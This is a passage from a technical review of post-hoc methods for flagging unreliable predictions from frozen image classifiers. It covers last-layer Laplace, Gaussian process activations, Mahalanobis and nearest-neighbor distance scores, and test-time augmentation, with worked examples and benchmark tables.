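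Computing the curvature takes one pass of the training inputs through the frozen network. It needs no labels, since the formula contains only the network's probabilities and features. Afterwards the maker can store the two small matrices with the network and doesn't need the training data again.

The prior precision λ needs more care. In the toy detector, the training scans contain no information about the second weight, so λ alone sets its variance. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 raises the probability for the strange scan with features 2 and 2 from 0.73 to 0.98, which removes the warning. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls steadily as the prior variance 1/λ grows and returns to its original value as the variance approaches zero. But a very large prior variance also makes the network underconfident on ordinary inputs.

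Weight decay implies a value for λ, but practitioners usually tune λ afterwards. They can maximize the likelihood of held-out labels, but Kristiadi and colleagues found that this tends to leave the network overconfident on outliers, so they added a term that rewards spread-out probabilities on a set of out-of-distribution images. Practitioners can also maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the training data. This requires no held-out set, and the Laplace approximation also provides an estimate of the marginal likelihood. None of these criteria is designed for catching errors. For that purpose, practitioners could choose the λ with the lowest AURC on held-out images, as Cattelan and Silva did with the temperature.

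### Confidence far from the training data

Much of the interest in the last-layer version comes from a result about ReLU networks, which alternate weighted sums with a function that sets negative numbers to zero. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, its logits eventually grow in proportion to the distance, and the largest probability approaches 1. A ReLU network can therefore be almost certain about inputs unlike anything in its training data. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this because the logits keep growing even after they are divided by a constant.

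Kristiadi and colleagues proved that, in the two-class case, a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. The features grow with distance, and the standard deviation √*v* grows in proportion to them. The ratio in the formula therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence approaches a limit below 1.

How far below 1 the confidence levels off depends on the direction. If the toy detector's two features grow together, it levels off at 0.73. If only the first feature grows, it levels off at 0.999999998, because the training data have fixed the first weight so tightly that even large distances add little relative uncertainty. The theorem allows both limits. It also applies only to inputs that are extremely far away. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the foreign images a deployed classifier meets lie at moderate distances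 that the theorem doesn't cover. The title of a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), indicates that a finite network's Gaussian leaves some overconfidence in place.

### Laplace Redux and later uses

Few practitioners used the Laplace approximation in 2021, which Daxberger and colleagues attributed in *Laplace Redux* to its reputation for being computationally demanding and hard to implement. They released a software library and compared many variants to choose its defaults. Applying the approximation only to the last layer of an already trained network usually worked better than applying it to all the weights, which tended to make the network underfit its training data. The library's default uses the last layer with a Kronecker-factored Hessian, sets the prior precision by marginal likelihood, and makes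 predictions with the probit approximation.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) tests used a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, and images of house numbers, scenes and objects from other classes. OOD AUROC is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random OOD image.

| Method | Average confidence on foreign images | OOD AUROC |
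|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, variant chosen for shifted data | 55.7% | 0.924 |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 65.4% | 0.940 |

The Laplace variants lowered confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) images by up to 20 points but hardly improved their separation from in-distribution images, because confidence on those fell too. A gain of 0.003 is smaller than the reported variation between runs. The ensemble separated the images better than the second Laplace variant, although it lowered confidence less. On handwritten digits, both Laplace variants had a slightly lower OOD AUROC than the original network.

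The calibration results were better. The default version of Laplace was the best calibrated of all the methods on ordinary test images, with the same accuracy as the original network. On rotated digits and corrupted photographs, Laplace came close to the deep ensemble or matched it. Daxberger and colleagues also tested the last-layer version on WILDS, a collection of realistic shifts such as tumor slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions. It was much better calibrated than the original networks, and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles. This is a mixed result, since temperature scaling is simpler, with only one number to set.

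Laplace with the probit formula added almost nothing to the running time, while the retrained alternatives took two to five times as long as the ordinary network in training and prediction.

Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, applied the method to early-exit networks, which have several classifiers along their depth and stop computing as soon as one is confident enough. An overconfident early classifier therefore causes avoidable errors. They gave each exit its own last-layer Laplace approximation without retraining, and averaged each exit's prediction with those of the earlier exits. They also did most of the sampling computation before deployment. For 1,000 classes and 50 samples, this reduces the operations that depend on the number of classes from about 435 million per image to 100,000. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation and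 averaging together raised accuracy at the second-to-last exit from 69.1% to 70.9%.

Baumann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models*, extended the method to CLIP, a vision-language model that processes images and texts in separate branches and compares their outputs by the angle between them. They put a Gaussian over the last-layer weights of each branch and derived a formula for the resulting uncertainty in the comparison. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy) fell from 6.3% to 1.9%, compared with 3.1% for temperature scaling. On a set of action-recognition videos, it fell from 11.5% to 3.6%, the same as with temperature scaling.

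Accuracy on the seven datasets changed by −0.2 to +1.6 points. More individual predictions may have switched than these net changes show, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. That would matter for an approved product, so here too the original class would have to stay the official output.

The CLIP study also addresses the problem that a frozen network's training data may be unavailable. Baumann and colleagues computed the curvature from 327,000 image-text pairs, less than 0.1% of the 400 million in the training set. When they instead used pairs from a different public collection, the results barely changed. The method added less than 5% to the running time of the smaller models and less than 1% to that of the largest.

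All of this evidence concerns calibration and foreign inputs. In their main experiments, these three papers don't report how well the Laplace scores separate wrong predictions from correct ones. Hofman and colleagues included Laplace scores in their 2026 benchmark of methods for deciding which predictions to reject.

### Gaussian Process Activations

Another approach keeps every weight fixed and treats the network's activations as uncertain. An activation function is the fixed function, such as ReLU, that a network applies to its weighted sums. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gaussian Process Activations (GAPA), which replaces this function at one or more layers with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and a variance at every point.

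GAPA passes training inputs through the frozen network once and stores the values that enter the chosen layer. It then uses a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the original activation function and whose observations are that function's values at the stored points. A Gaussian process adjusts its mean according to the gap between the observations and the prior mean. This gap is zero at every stored point, so the posterior mean equals the original function everywhere.

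The variance depends on the data. In the simplest case, with one stored point and a kernel of unit height and width, the variance at distance *r* from that point is 1 − *e*^(−*r*²). It is 0 at the stored point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. For real networks, Bergna and colleagues compress the stored points into clusters and use only the 50 nearest clusters for each input. Leaving points out can raise the variance but never lower it, so this shortcut is conservative.

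The method then propagates the variance to the output. A weighted sum multiplies each incoming variance by its squared weight and adds the results, and a later activation function multiplies the variance by its squared slope. One run of the network produces the original logits and a variance for each. The method needs no labels or retraining.

The logits are identical to the original ones by construction, as are the average logits in last-layer Laplace. The probabilities differ because, for classification, Bergna and colleagues divide each logit by its own variance term. This step can also change the predicted class, as it did from cat to dog in the toy classifier. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy matched that of the original networks to the last reported digit. Guaranteeing identical predictions would still require taking the class from the original logits and using the new probabilities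 only as a score.

On CIFAR-10 classifiers, with house numbers as the foreign images, GAPA separated the two better than last-layer Laplace did:

| Method | OOD AUROC, ResNet-44 | OOD AUROC, ResNet-56 | Negative log-likelihood, ResNet-56 | Test time, ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.885 | 0.924 | 0.252 | 0.9 s |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.894 | 0.933 | 0.202 | 2.2 s |
| GAPA | 0.931 | 0.953 | 0.230 | 3.3 s |

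Last-layer Laplace had a better likelihood than GAPA on ResNet-56, so the choice between them depends on how the score will be used. On three regression datasets, GAPA had a clearly better likelihood than last-layer Laplace, whose likelihood was close to the original network's. GAPA also trains a small noise-estimating network for regression, which may explain part of that gap.

The largest difference appeared on a language model, LLaMA-3.2-3B. The task was to distinguish Wikipedia text, which supplied the stored points, from general web text. GAPA did better than any single temperature, even one chosen on the test data, while last-layer Laplace did no better than chance. Bergna and colleagues found that the curvature estimate was close to zero. Without the data's contribution to the curvature, Σ is just the prior covariance, and *v* becomes the squared length of the feature vector divided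 by λ, which doesn't depend on which features were common in the reference text.

Although GAPA is post-hoc, it has to store activations, and Bergna and colleagues name the memory this requires as its main limitation. It also replaces functions inside the network, whereas last-layer Laplace can run beside the network on a copy of the features. GAPA leaves the weights unchanged and can leave the predictions unchanged, but it changes more of the running software than last-layer Laplace does.

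The tests again cover calibration and out-of-distribution inputs. Bergna and colleagues come closest to testing failure detection with three pet photographs, in which the uncertain regions of the network's outline coincide with its mistakes.

### When a strange input gets familiar features

Last-layer Laplace computes everything from the features, so two inputs with the same features get the same logit, variance and score, however different the inputs are. If the frozen layers turn a strange scan into the features 2 and 0, the toy detector gives it a probability of 0.98 and a variance of 0.1, the same as an ordinary scan with those features. The two scans get identical results whatever the value of λ.

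Researchers call this feature collapse. A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs can give an image of an airplane the same features as a cat or dog, and its training does little to prevent this. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that when a few cues predict the label well, discarding the rest of the input may even improve results on the training distribution.

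A more elaborate last layer doesn't fix feature collapse. According to *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021), a Gaussian process on top of the features gives high confidence to any input whose features resemble the training features, including collapsed inputs. Training several last layers on one frozen network has the same limit. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026), which proposes such a method, treats collapse as a property of the frozen layers that variety among the last layers cannot undo. GAPA also has this limit if the collapse happens before the layer where it stores its activations.

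Gillis and Trappenberg list two inherited limitations of last-layer Laplace. It ignores epistemic uncertainty in the features, and it assumes a single Gaussian around one solution, although a network retrained from a different random start could settle on quite different weights.

A comparison between last-layer and all-layer Laplace gives some idea of how much the earlier layers matter. With all the weights uncertain, the variance of a logit also depends on what happens in the earlier layers, so two inputs with the same features can get different variances. Bergna and colleagues ran both versions with Kronecker factors, and their OOD AUROCs were:

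| Familiar images and foreign images | Original network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, clothing | 0.919 | 0.923 | 0.971 |
| Clothing, handwritten digits | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (ResNet-44) | 0.885 | 0.894 | 0.855 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (ResNet-56) | 0.924 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

On the digits and clothing, where the networks had only two layers, the last-layer version gained almost nothing and the all-layer version gained a lot, so much of the useful uncertainty was in the earlier weights. On the deeper ResNets, the all-layer version did worse than the original network, which is consistent with Daxberger and colleagues' finding that a Gaussian over all the weights can harm the fit. Treating the feature extractor as fixed can therefore miss important uncertainty, but extending the approximation to every layer doesn't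 reliably capture it.

Variance can be small even without collapse, because every additional training input adds curvature and shrinks Σ. In the regression setting, Kim and colleagues prove that *v* goes to zero as the training features accumulate in every direction, which leaves only the noise estimate. Likewise, when a classifier has a large and varied training set, *v* is close to zero for most inputs, so the Laplace probability is close to the original one and the method ranks errors nearly as MSP does. It can improve most on MSP where a prediction is wrong because the input is unusual and this is visible in the features. Like MSP, it misses errors on inputs with ordinary features and a high logit.

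The known protections against feature collapse apply during training. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) constrains the feature extractor so that distances between features stay within fixed bounds of the distances between inputs, which keeps dissimilar inputs from being mapped to the same features. Developers can't add this constraint to a frozen network, but they can measure how much the features of unfamiliar inputs overlap with those of familiar ones.

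## Distance from the training data in feature space

An input can also be suspicious because its features are far from those of every training image. Last-layer Laplace responds to this distance indirectly, through the spread of plausible weights, while distance methods measure it directly, without using the last layer. The best known distance method is the Mahalanobis score, which uses a distance that P. C. Mahalanobis defined in 1936.

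### The Mahalanobis score

To prepare the score, the maker runs the labeled training images through the frozen network once and stores their features. The maker then averages the features of each class *c* to get a class mean μ₍c₎, subtracts from each image's features the mean of its own class, and computes the covariance matrix of what remains:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\phi_i-\mu_{y_i})(\phi_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top$$

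Here *yᵢ* is the class of training image *i*. All classes share the one matrix *S*, which describes how features scatter around their class mean. For a new input with features φ, the software computes the squared distance to every class mean:

$$d_c = (\phi-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c)$$

The smallest of these distances, with its sign reversed, is the confidence score.

The inverse of *S* rescales each direction by how much the training features vary in it. Suppose a network has two uncorrelated features, *x* and *y*, with variances 4 and 0.25, and the class "cat" has its mean at (0, 0). The squared distance of a point (*x*, *y*) from that mean is *x*²/4 + *y*²/0.25. The point (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is 9. The point (3, 0) is twice as far away in Euclidean distance but only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so its squared distance is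 2.25.

If cat features follow a Gaussian, about 32% of cats have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (3, 0), and about 1% have a larger one than (0, 1.5). A threshold of 5.99 on the squared distance would accept 95% of cats, so a monitor using it would accept (3, 0) and reject (0, 1.5).

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the method requires storing 1,000 class means and one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, about 6.2 million numbers in total. It does not change the network's predictions.

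### What the softmax cancels

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the score and justified it by a link to the softmax. Suppose the features of every class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance *S*. The log probability of features φ under class *c* is then, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}d_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\phi^\top S^{-1}\phi + \mu_c^\top S^{-1}\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top S^{-1}\mu_c$$

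The term with φ on both sides is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the classes. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what a network's last layer computes. Gaussian classes therefore lead to a softmax classifier. Lee and colleagues conjectured that, conversely, a trained softmax classifier has roughly Gaussian features. The algebra doesn't imply this, but they found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own softmax.

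The canceled term carries the information about how unusual the features are. Add a class "dog" to the example, as common as cats, with its mean at (8, 0) and the same variances:

| Features | Squared distance to cat mean | Squared distance to dog mean | Probability of cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 6.25 | 0.88 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 25 | 0.9997 |

The network classifies both inputs as "cat". MSP is higher for (0, 1.5), which is far from the dogs, while the Mahalanobis score is higher for (3, 0), which is well within the usual spread of cats.

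Lee and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the OOD data. OOD AUROC was 0.899 for MSP and 0.939 for the Mahalanobis score. Two additions raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC to 0.991. One changes each input's pixels slightly in the direction that raises its score, which requires a backward pass and another forward pass. The other computes distances at several layers and combines them with weights fitted on validation samples. With both additions, a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images rejected 96% of the house numbers, compared with 55% for the Mahalanobis score alone and 32% for MSP.

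Using several layers may also help against feature collapse, since an earlier layer can still separate inputs whose final features are nearly the same. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the distances over a network's blocks and reports that in deeper networks, intermediate features give a better signal than the final features alone.

### Relative distance and nearest neighbors

Jie Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis score in 2021 to detect foreign inputs that resemble the training classes. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to this overall Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. In the cat and dog example, the overall mean is (4, 0) and the overall variances are 20 and 0.25. The point (0, 1.5) has an overall distance of 9.8 and a relative distance of −0.8, while the point (3, 0) has distances of 0.05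 and 2.2.

The point (3, 0) is now the more suspicious of the two, as it is under MSP. The vertical feature varies as much within each class as it does overall, so the subtraction removes nearly all of its effect and leaves mostly the evidence about which class the input belongs to.

Nearest-neighbor scores drop the Gaussian assumption. Yiyou Sun and colleagues' 2022 version scales feature vectors to unit length, stores those of the training images, and scores a new input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest stored vector. Storing ResNet-50 features for the 1.28 million ImageNet training images takes about 2.6 billion numbers, over 400 times as many as the Mahalanobis score needs. Even so, *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that a nearest-neighbor score was faster and more accurate than a Mahalanobis score in its tests. On other networks the ranking is reversed.

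### Why the score fails on some networks

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tests the distance scores on 44 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It reports the false-positive rate, the share of foreign images that a monitor accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. On NINCO, a set of foreign images screened to exclude objects from ImageNet's classes, the Mahalanobis score had a false-positive rate of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with a SwinV2 transformer, although the SwinV2 network classifies ImageNet images more accurately (87.1% against 84.5%).

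Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length. With 1,024 independent features of variance 1, for example, nearly all vectors have a length between 30 and 34. The SwinV2 network also has 1,024 features, but its feature vectors varied widely in length, both within and between classes. Some classes also had more scattered features than others, so a single shared covariance fitted many classes badly.

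As a result, the score depended heavily on the length of the feature vector. Images with short vectors got small distances whether they were foreign or not. When Müller and Hein artificially lengthened the foreign images' vectors, the score detected more of them, and when they shortened the vectors, it detected fewer. Black or single-colored images, such as a blank frame from a faulty scanner, tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors, so the score can miss foreign inputs that a person would easily recognize. Out of 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, 10 had a false-positive rate of at least 10% with the SwinV2 network, and 14 did with a transformer pretrained by the CLIP method.

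Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. After this change, none of the 17 synthetic kinds reached a false-positive rate of 10% on either network. On photographs, the false-positive rate averaged over five foreign datasets improved for 41 of the 44 classifiers:

| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Nearest neighbors | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
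|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | 90.1% | 27.0% | 25.8% | 19.7% | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 88.2% | 35.0% | 30.8% | 27.8% | 25.8% | 18.8% |
| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.1% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 36.9% | 26.7% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | 84.5% | 46.5% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 30.8% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 72.0% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 62.5% | 52.0% |
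| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 78.7% | 54.0% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 90.2% | 44.5% |
| Average of 44 | 84.4% | 52.7% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% |

The three exceptions are the ordinary ResNet-50 and two vision transformers trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. The feature lengths of those transformers already varied little, so they needed no correction. The plain score did worst on a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class images together. It accepted 95.5% of foreign images, about the same share as of ordinary images, so it was useless as a monitor.

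A shared covariance that fits badly also spreads false alarms unevenly across classes. With the SwinV2 network, the 5% of ordinary images that the plain score rejected came from 634 of the 1,000 classes. Scaling the features to unit length raised this to 728, which still left 272 classes with no false alarms.

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) divides each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, so that β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 scales it to unit length. The best β differed between networks. Choosing it from the geometry of the familiar features, without any foreign images, usually did better than fixing it at 0 or 1. This suits a maker who has the training data but can't predict what foreign inputs will arrive.

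The gain also depends on the dataset. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four smaller image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis score in 93% of the comparisons on a VGG-13 network and 61% on a vision transformer, but it was rarely among the best scores overall. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis++ ranked first more often than any other score.

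### Distant features and foreign inputs

Better scaling doesn't answer Li and colleagues' objection that using supervised classifiers to detect foreign inputs is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, but a foreign input can have ordinary features.

A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. When it was then given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, a clear case of feature collapse. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

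To find out how much of the problem comes from the features and how much from the score, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both ImageNet images and foreign images, then tested it on new images of both kinds. A real monitor can't be trained this way, because its maker doesn't have the foreign inputs in advance. The researchers treat the oracle's AUROC as a ceiling for any score computed from the same features, and its shortfall from 1 as error that no such score can remove. Even for a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, the shortfall was over 0.05 on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

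The linear oracle sets only an approximate ceiling, because a distance score might beat it in some cases. For example, if unfamiliar features surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, distance from the center could separate them but a linear boundary could not. None of the six scores compared beat the oracle on ImageNet-OOD.

Most scores also fall well short of the ceiling. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to feature directions that are irrelevant to the particular foreign inputs and only add noise to the distance. When they used the foreign images to choose how many principal directions to keep (between 32 and 256), the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best against ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and pictures of plants and animals, so a maker who doesn't know which foreign inputs will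 come can't choose directions this way. The relative Mahalanobis score, which is designed to discount unhelpful directions using only familiar data, helped on ResNets but gave little or no gain on vision transformers.

Even a good model of the familiar data may not give the best score for detecting foreign inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Someone who has only the familiar data would naturally score inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. This score is the same at −2 and 2, though foreign inputs are far more likely at 2. Using the input's value as the score raises the AUROC to 0.921, but choosing that score requires knowing on which side the foreign inputs lie.

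Li and colleagues took a Gaussian model of a ResNet-50's features and replaced its fitted covariance step by step with an identity matrix. As they did so, the model described the ImageNet features less and less well, yet it got steadily better at detecting images from ImageNet-OOD. This casts some doubt on Müller and Hein's explanation that unit-length features help because they fit the Gaussian assumption better, but not on the improvement they reported on 41 classifiers.

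Changing the distance measure may not improve detection of foreign inputs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores both fail when the features of familiar and foreign inputs lie almost entirely in the few directions that separate the classes. The Mahalanobis score could in principle amplify tiny differences in the remaining directions, but software limits this by adding a small constant to the covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable.

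### A trained class counted as foreign

Some bad results for distance scores come from flawed tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a test on scanned tobacco-industry documents in which a detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test labeled memos as out-of-distribution, although the network had learned a "Memo" class in training and the detector's reference data included memos. The detector correctly gave memos small distances, which the test counted as errors.

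| Foreign class | Mahalanobis AUROC | Nearest-neighbor AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Memos, included in training and reference data | 0.555 | 0.634 |
| Memos, after retraining without them | 0.937 | 0.924 |
| Advertisements, never in training | 0.970 | 0.961 |

The advertisement test used the original network. The owner of a frozen network can therefore run a valid test without retraining, by choosing a class that was never in the training data.

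The fault was in how this particular test was built. Balachandran devised a check for such leaks and ran it on 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign image datasets. It flagged only one pair, a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. Those two datasets are hard to tell apart, but the pair has no leak. Standard image benchmarks can have a different flaw, in that some of their foreign images contain objects from the familiar classes. Müller and Hein therefore also reported results on NINCO alone, where Mahalanobis++ lowered the average false-positive rate by 10.9 points, compared with 7.6 across all five datasets.

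Correcting the test does not remove Li and colleagues' objection. When the memos were properly held out, a classifier trained on labeled memos using signals from the same network reached an AUROC of 0.985, still higher than the Mahalanobis score's 0.937.

### What defenders can reply

A defender of distance scores can argue that the dog example is not typical. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detecting foreign inputs from familiar data alone is impossible in general, even if the two kinds never overlap. It is possible if a gap of at least some known distance separates them. A detector can then accept every input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts a foreign input, and it accepts nearly all familiar ones as the training set grows. This is a nearest-neighbor rule, so the theorem justifies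 distance scores wherever the gap exists. No such gap separated the dogs from the cats in the features of the three-class network.

The dispute is then about whether a given product's features separate the foreign inputs it will receive from its training data. This depends heavily on the network's size and training. A network pretrained on millions of varied images may have learned what a dog looks like even if dogs are not among its classes. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining generally helps but consider it insufficient. In Müller and Hein's results, the five networks with the lowest false-positive rates for Mahalanobis++ had all been pretrained on data beyond the standard ImageNet classes.

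Defenders can also argue that a frozen network has no better options. Li and colleagues regard an extra class for "anything else" as the most natural repair, but adding one means retraining the network, and even then it can fail. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A monitor that misses a fifth of foreign inputs is still worth having if the alternative is to miss them all, provided nobody takes the absence of a warning as proof that an input is familiar.

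### Error or only strangeness

This defense concerns foreign inputs, but a monitor for silent failures has to find wrong predictions. In the cat and dog example, the two aims conflict even though the Gaussian assumption holds exactly. The input at (3, 0) has a 12% chance of being a dog and the input at (0, 1.5) has a 0.03% chance, yet the Mahalanobis score ranks (0, 1.5) as more suspicious. As long as every input is a cat or a dog, Chow's rule applies and MSP is the better score for finding errors.

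In real networks, the Mahalanobis score also detects unfamiliar inputs mostly through feature directions that hardly affect the predicted class. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, sorted the principal directions of a CIFAR-10 ResNet's 512 features by variance. A classifier using only the 9 directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while a classifier using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. Yet a score computed from those 503 directions, without class information, separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.939, the same as the full Mahalanobis score.

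A network can easily be right about an image that is unusual only in those directions. For example, a scan from a new hospital may have a different noise pattern, which raises its distance, but the bleed is just as visible. Li and colleagues argue that developers build and train networks so that their predictions don't change with such differences, and that flagging every one works against that aim.

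Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested error detection directly, following the protocol of Jaeger and colleagues' FD-Shifts benchmark. On ordinary test images, scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at finding misclassifications for both the VGG-13 network and the vision transformer. On the VGG-13 network, scores based on feature geometry became competitive only as the foreign images grew more different from the training data. In the tests with foreign images, every foreign image counted as an error and every familiar image was correctly classified, so detecting errors was the same task as detecting foreign images.

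The usefulness of distance therefore depends on the mix of inputs. If 100 of 10,000 images show objects from no known class, the SwinV2-B network, which is 87.1% accurate on familiar images, makes about 1,277 errors on the other 9,900 and 100 on the unknown objects. At the 95% threshold, Mahalanobis++ catches about 73 of the unknown objects and flags 495 familiar images. If distance were unrelated to error among familiar images, about 64 of those 495 would be errors, so the monitor would catch 137 of 1,377 errors, or 10%. If half of the 10,000 images showed unknown objects, the same monitor would catch about 65% of the errors. Distance probably has some relation to error on familiar images, which would raise both figures, but the maker of a frozen network would have to measure that relation on labeled images and still guess how many unknown objects will arrive.

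## Agreement across altered copies of an input

Distance scores need the network's features and training data, which the buyer of a sealed device doesn't have. Test-time augmentation (TTA) only requires running the network several times. The software makes altered copies of an input, for example by mirroring it, cropping it or changing its brightness, then runs the frozen network on each copy and compares the outputs. A prediction that changes when the image has barely changed is suspect. Fang and colleagues' check on the brain-bleed detector instead compared the outputs of several networks on the same scan.

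Developers first averaged a network's outputs across altered copies of an input to improve accuracy. In 2018, Murat Ayhan and Philipp Berens proposed using the spread of those outputs to measure uncertainty. In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2019), Wang, Li and colleagues applied the idea to networks that outline organs or tumors. They criticized earlier work for using test-time augmentation without a theoretical basis.

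### Scores from ten copies

Suppose a bleed detector gives "no bleed" a probability of 0.9 on two scans, A and B, so MSP ranks them equally. The software then makes ten altered copies of each scan. The probability stays at 0.9 on all ten copies of A. On B, it stays at 0.9 on six copies but falls to 0.2 on the other four, which changes their predicted class to "bleed". A third scan, C, gets 0.62 on the original and on every copy.

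The simplest score is the vote share, the fraction of copies that keep the original class. Others use the probabilities. Let *p*ₖ be the output for copy *k*, *p̄* the average over all *K* copies, and *H* the entropy. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) + I$$

The first part is the mean entropy of the separate outputs. The remainder, *I*, is the mutual information, which is zero when all the copies get the same output and grows as the outputs diverge.

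| Score | Scan A | Scan B | Scan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average probability of "no bleed" | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Variance of that probability | 0 | 0.118 | 0 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.325 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Mean entropy | 0.325 | 0.395 | 0.664 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |

Scans B and C have the same average output and the same total entropy. Each output on scan C has low confidence, while the outputs on scan B are fairly confident but disagree. Vote share, variance and mutual information flag only scan B, so they would miss scan C, which MSP would flag.

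When the runs differ in the network's weights instead of the input, as in Bayesian methods, researchers usually call the mean entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues note that this split has been criticized for lacking properties that a principled separation should have. The labels are even harder to justify for TTA, because the weights never vary. Ayhan and Berens classed the uncertainty they measured as aleatoric, while *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) treats disagreement between crops of an image as an epistemic signal.

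### Adding a score or replacing the prediction

The software can keep the original prediction as its output and attach a score from the copies, which is prediction-preserving. It can instead output the average, which changes the approved behavior. The average for scan B still favors "no bleed". But if the network had given "no bleed" 0.7 on the six agreeing copies and 0.1 on the other four, the average would be 0.46, and the output would switch to "bleed" against the original result and six of the ten copies.

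In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) examined when a simple average is a poor way to combine the outputs. They found that averaging can turn many correct predictions into errors even when it raises overall accuracy. A manufacturer who replaced an approved device's output with the average could therefore make the device fail on some cases that the approved version got right.

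Averaging predictions over altered copies (TTA) can also lower accuracy. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, tested four kinds of model on three sets of small medical images, averaging over 50 copies. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 combinations. A ResNet-18 on colon tissue dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%, and the one gain was 1.6 points on skin lesions. Medeiros used images of 28 × 28 pixels and networks trained without altered images, both of which make TTA look worse than it would in many products. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (2026) reports a gain of 0.38 percentage points from averaging over six versions of each retinal photograph.

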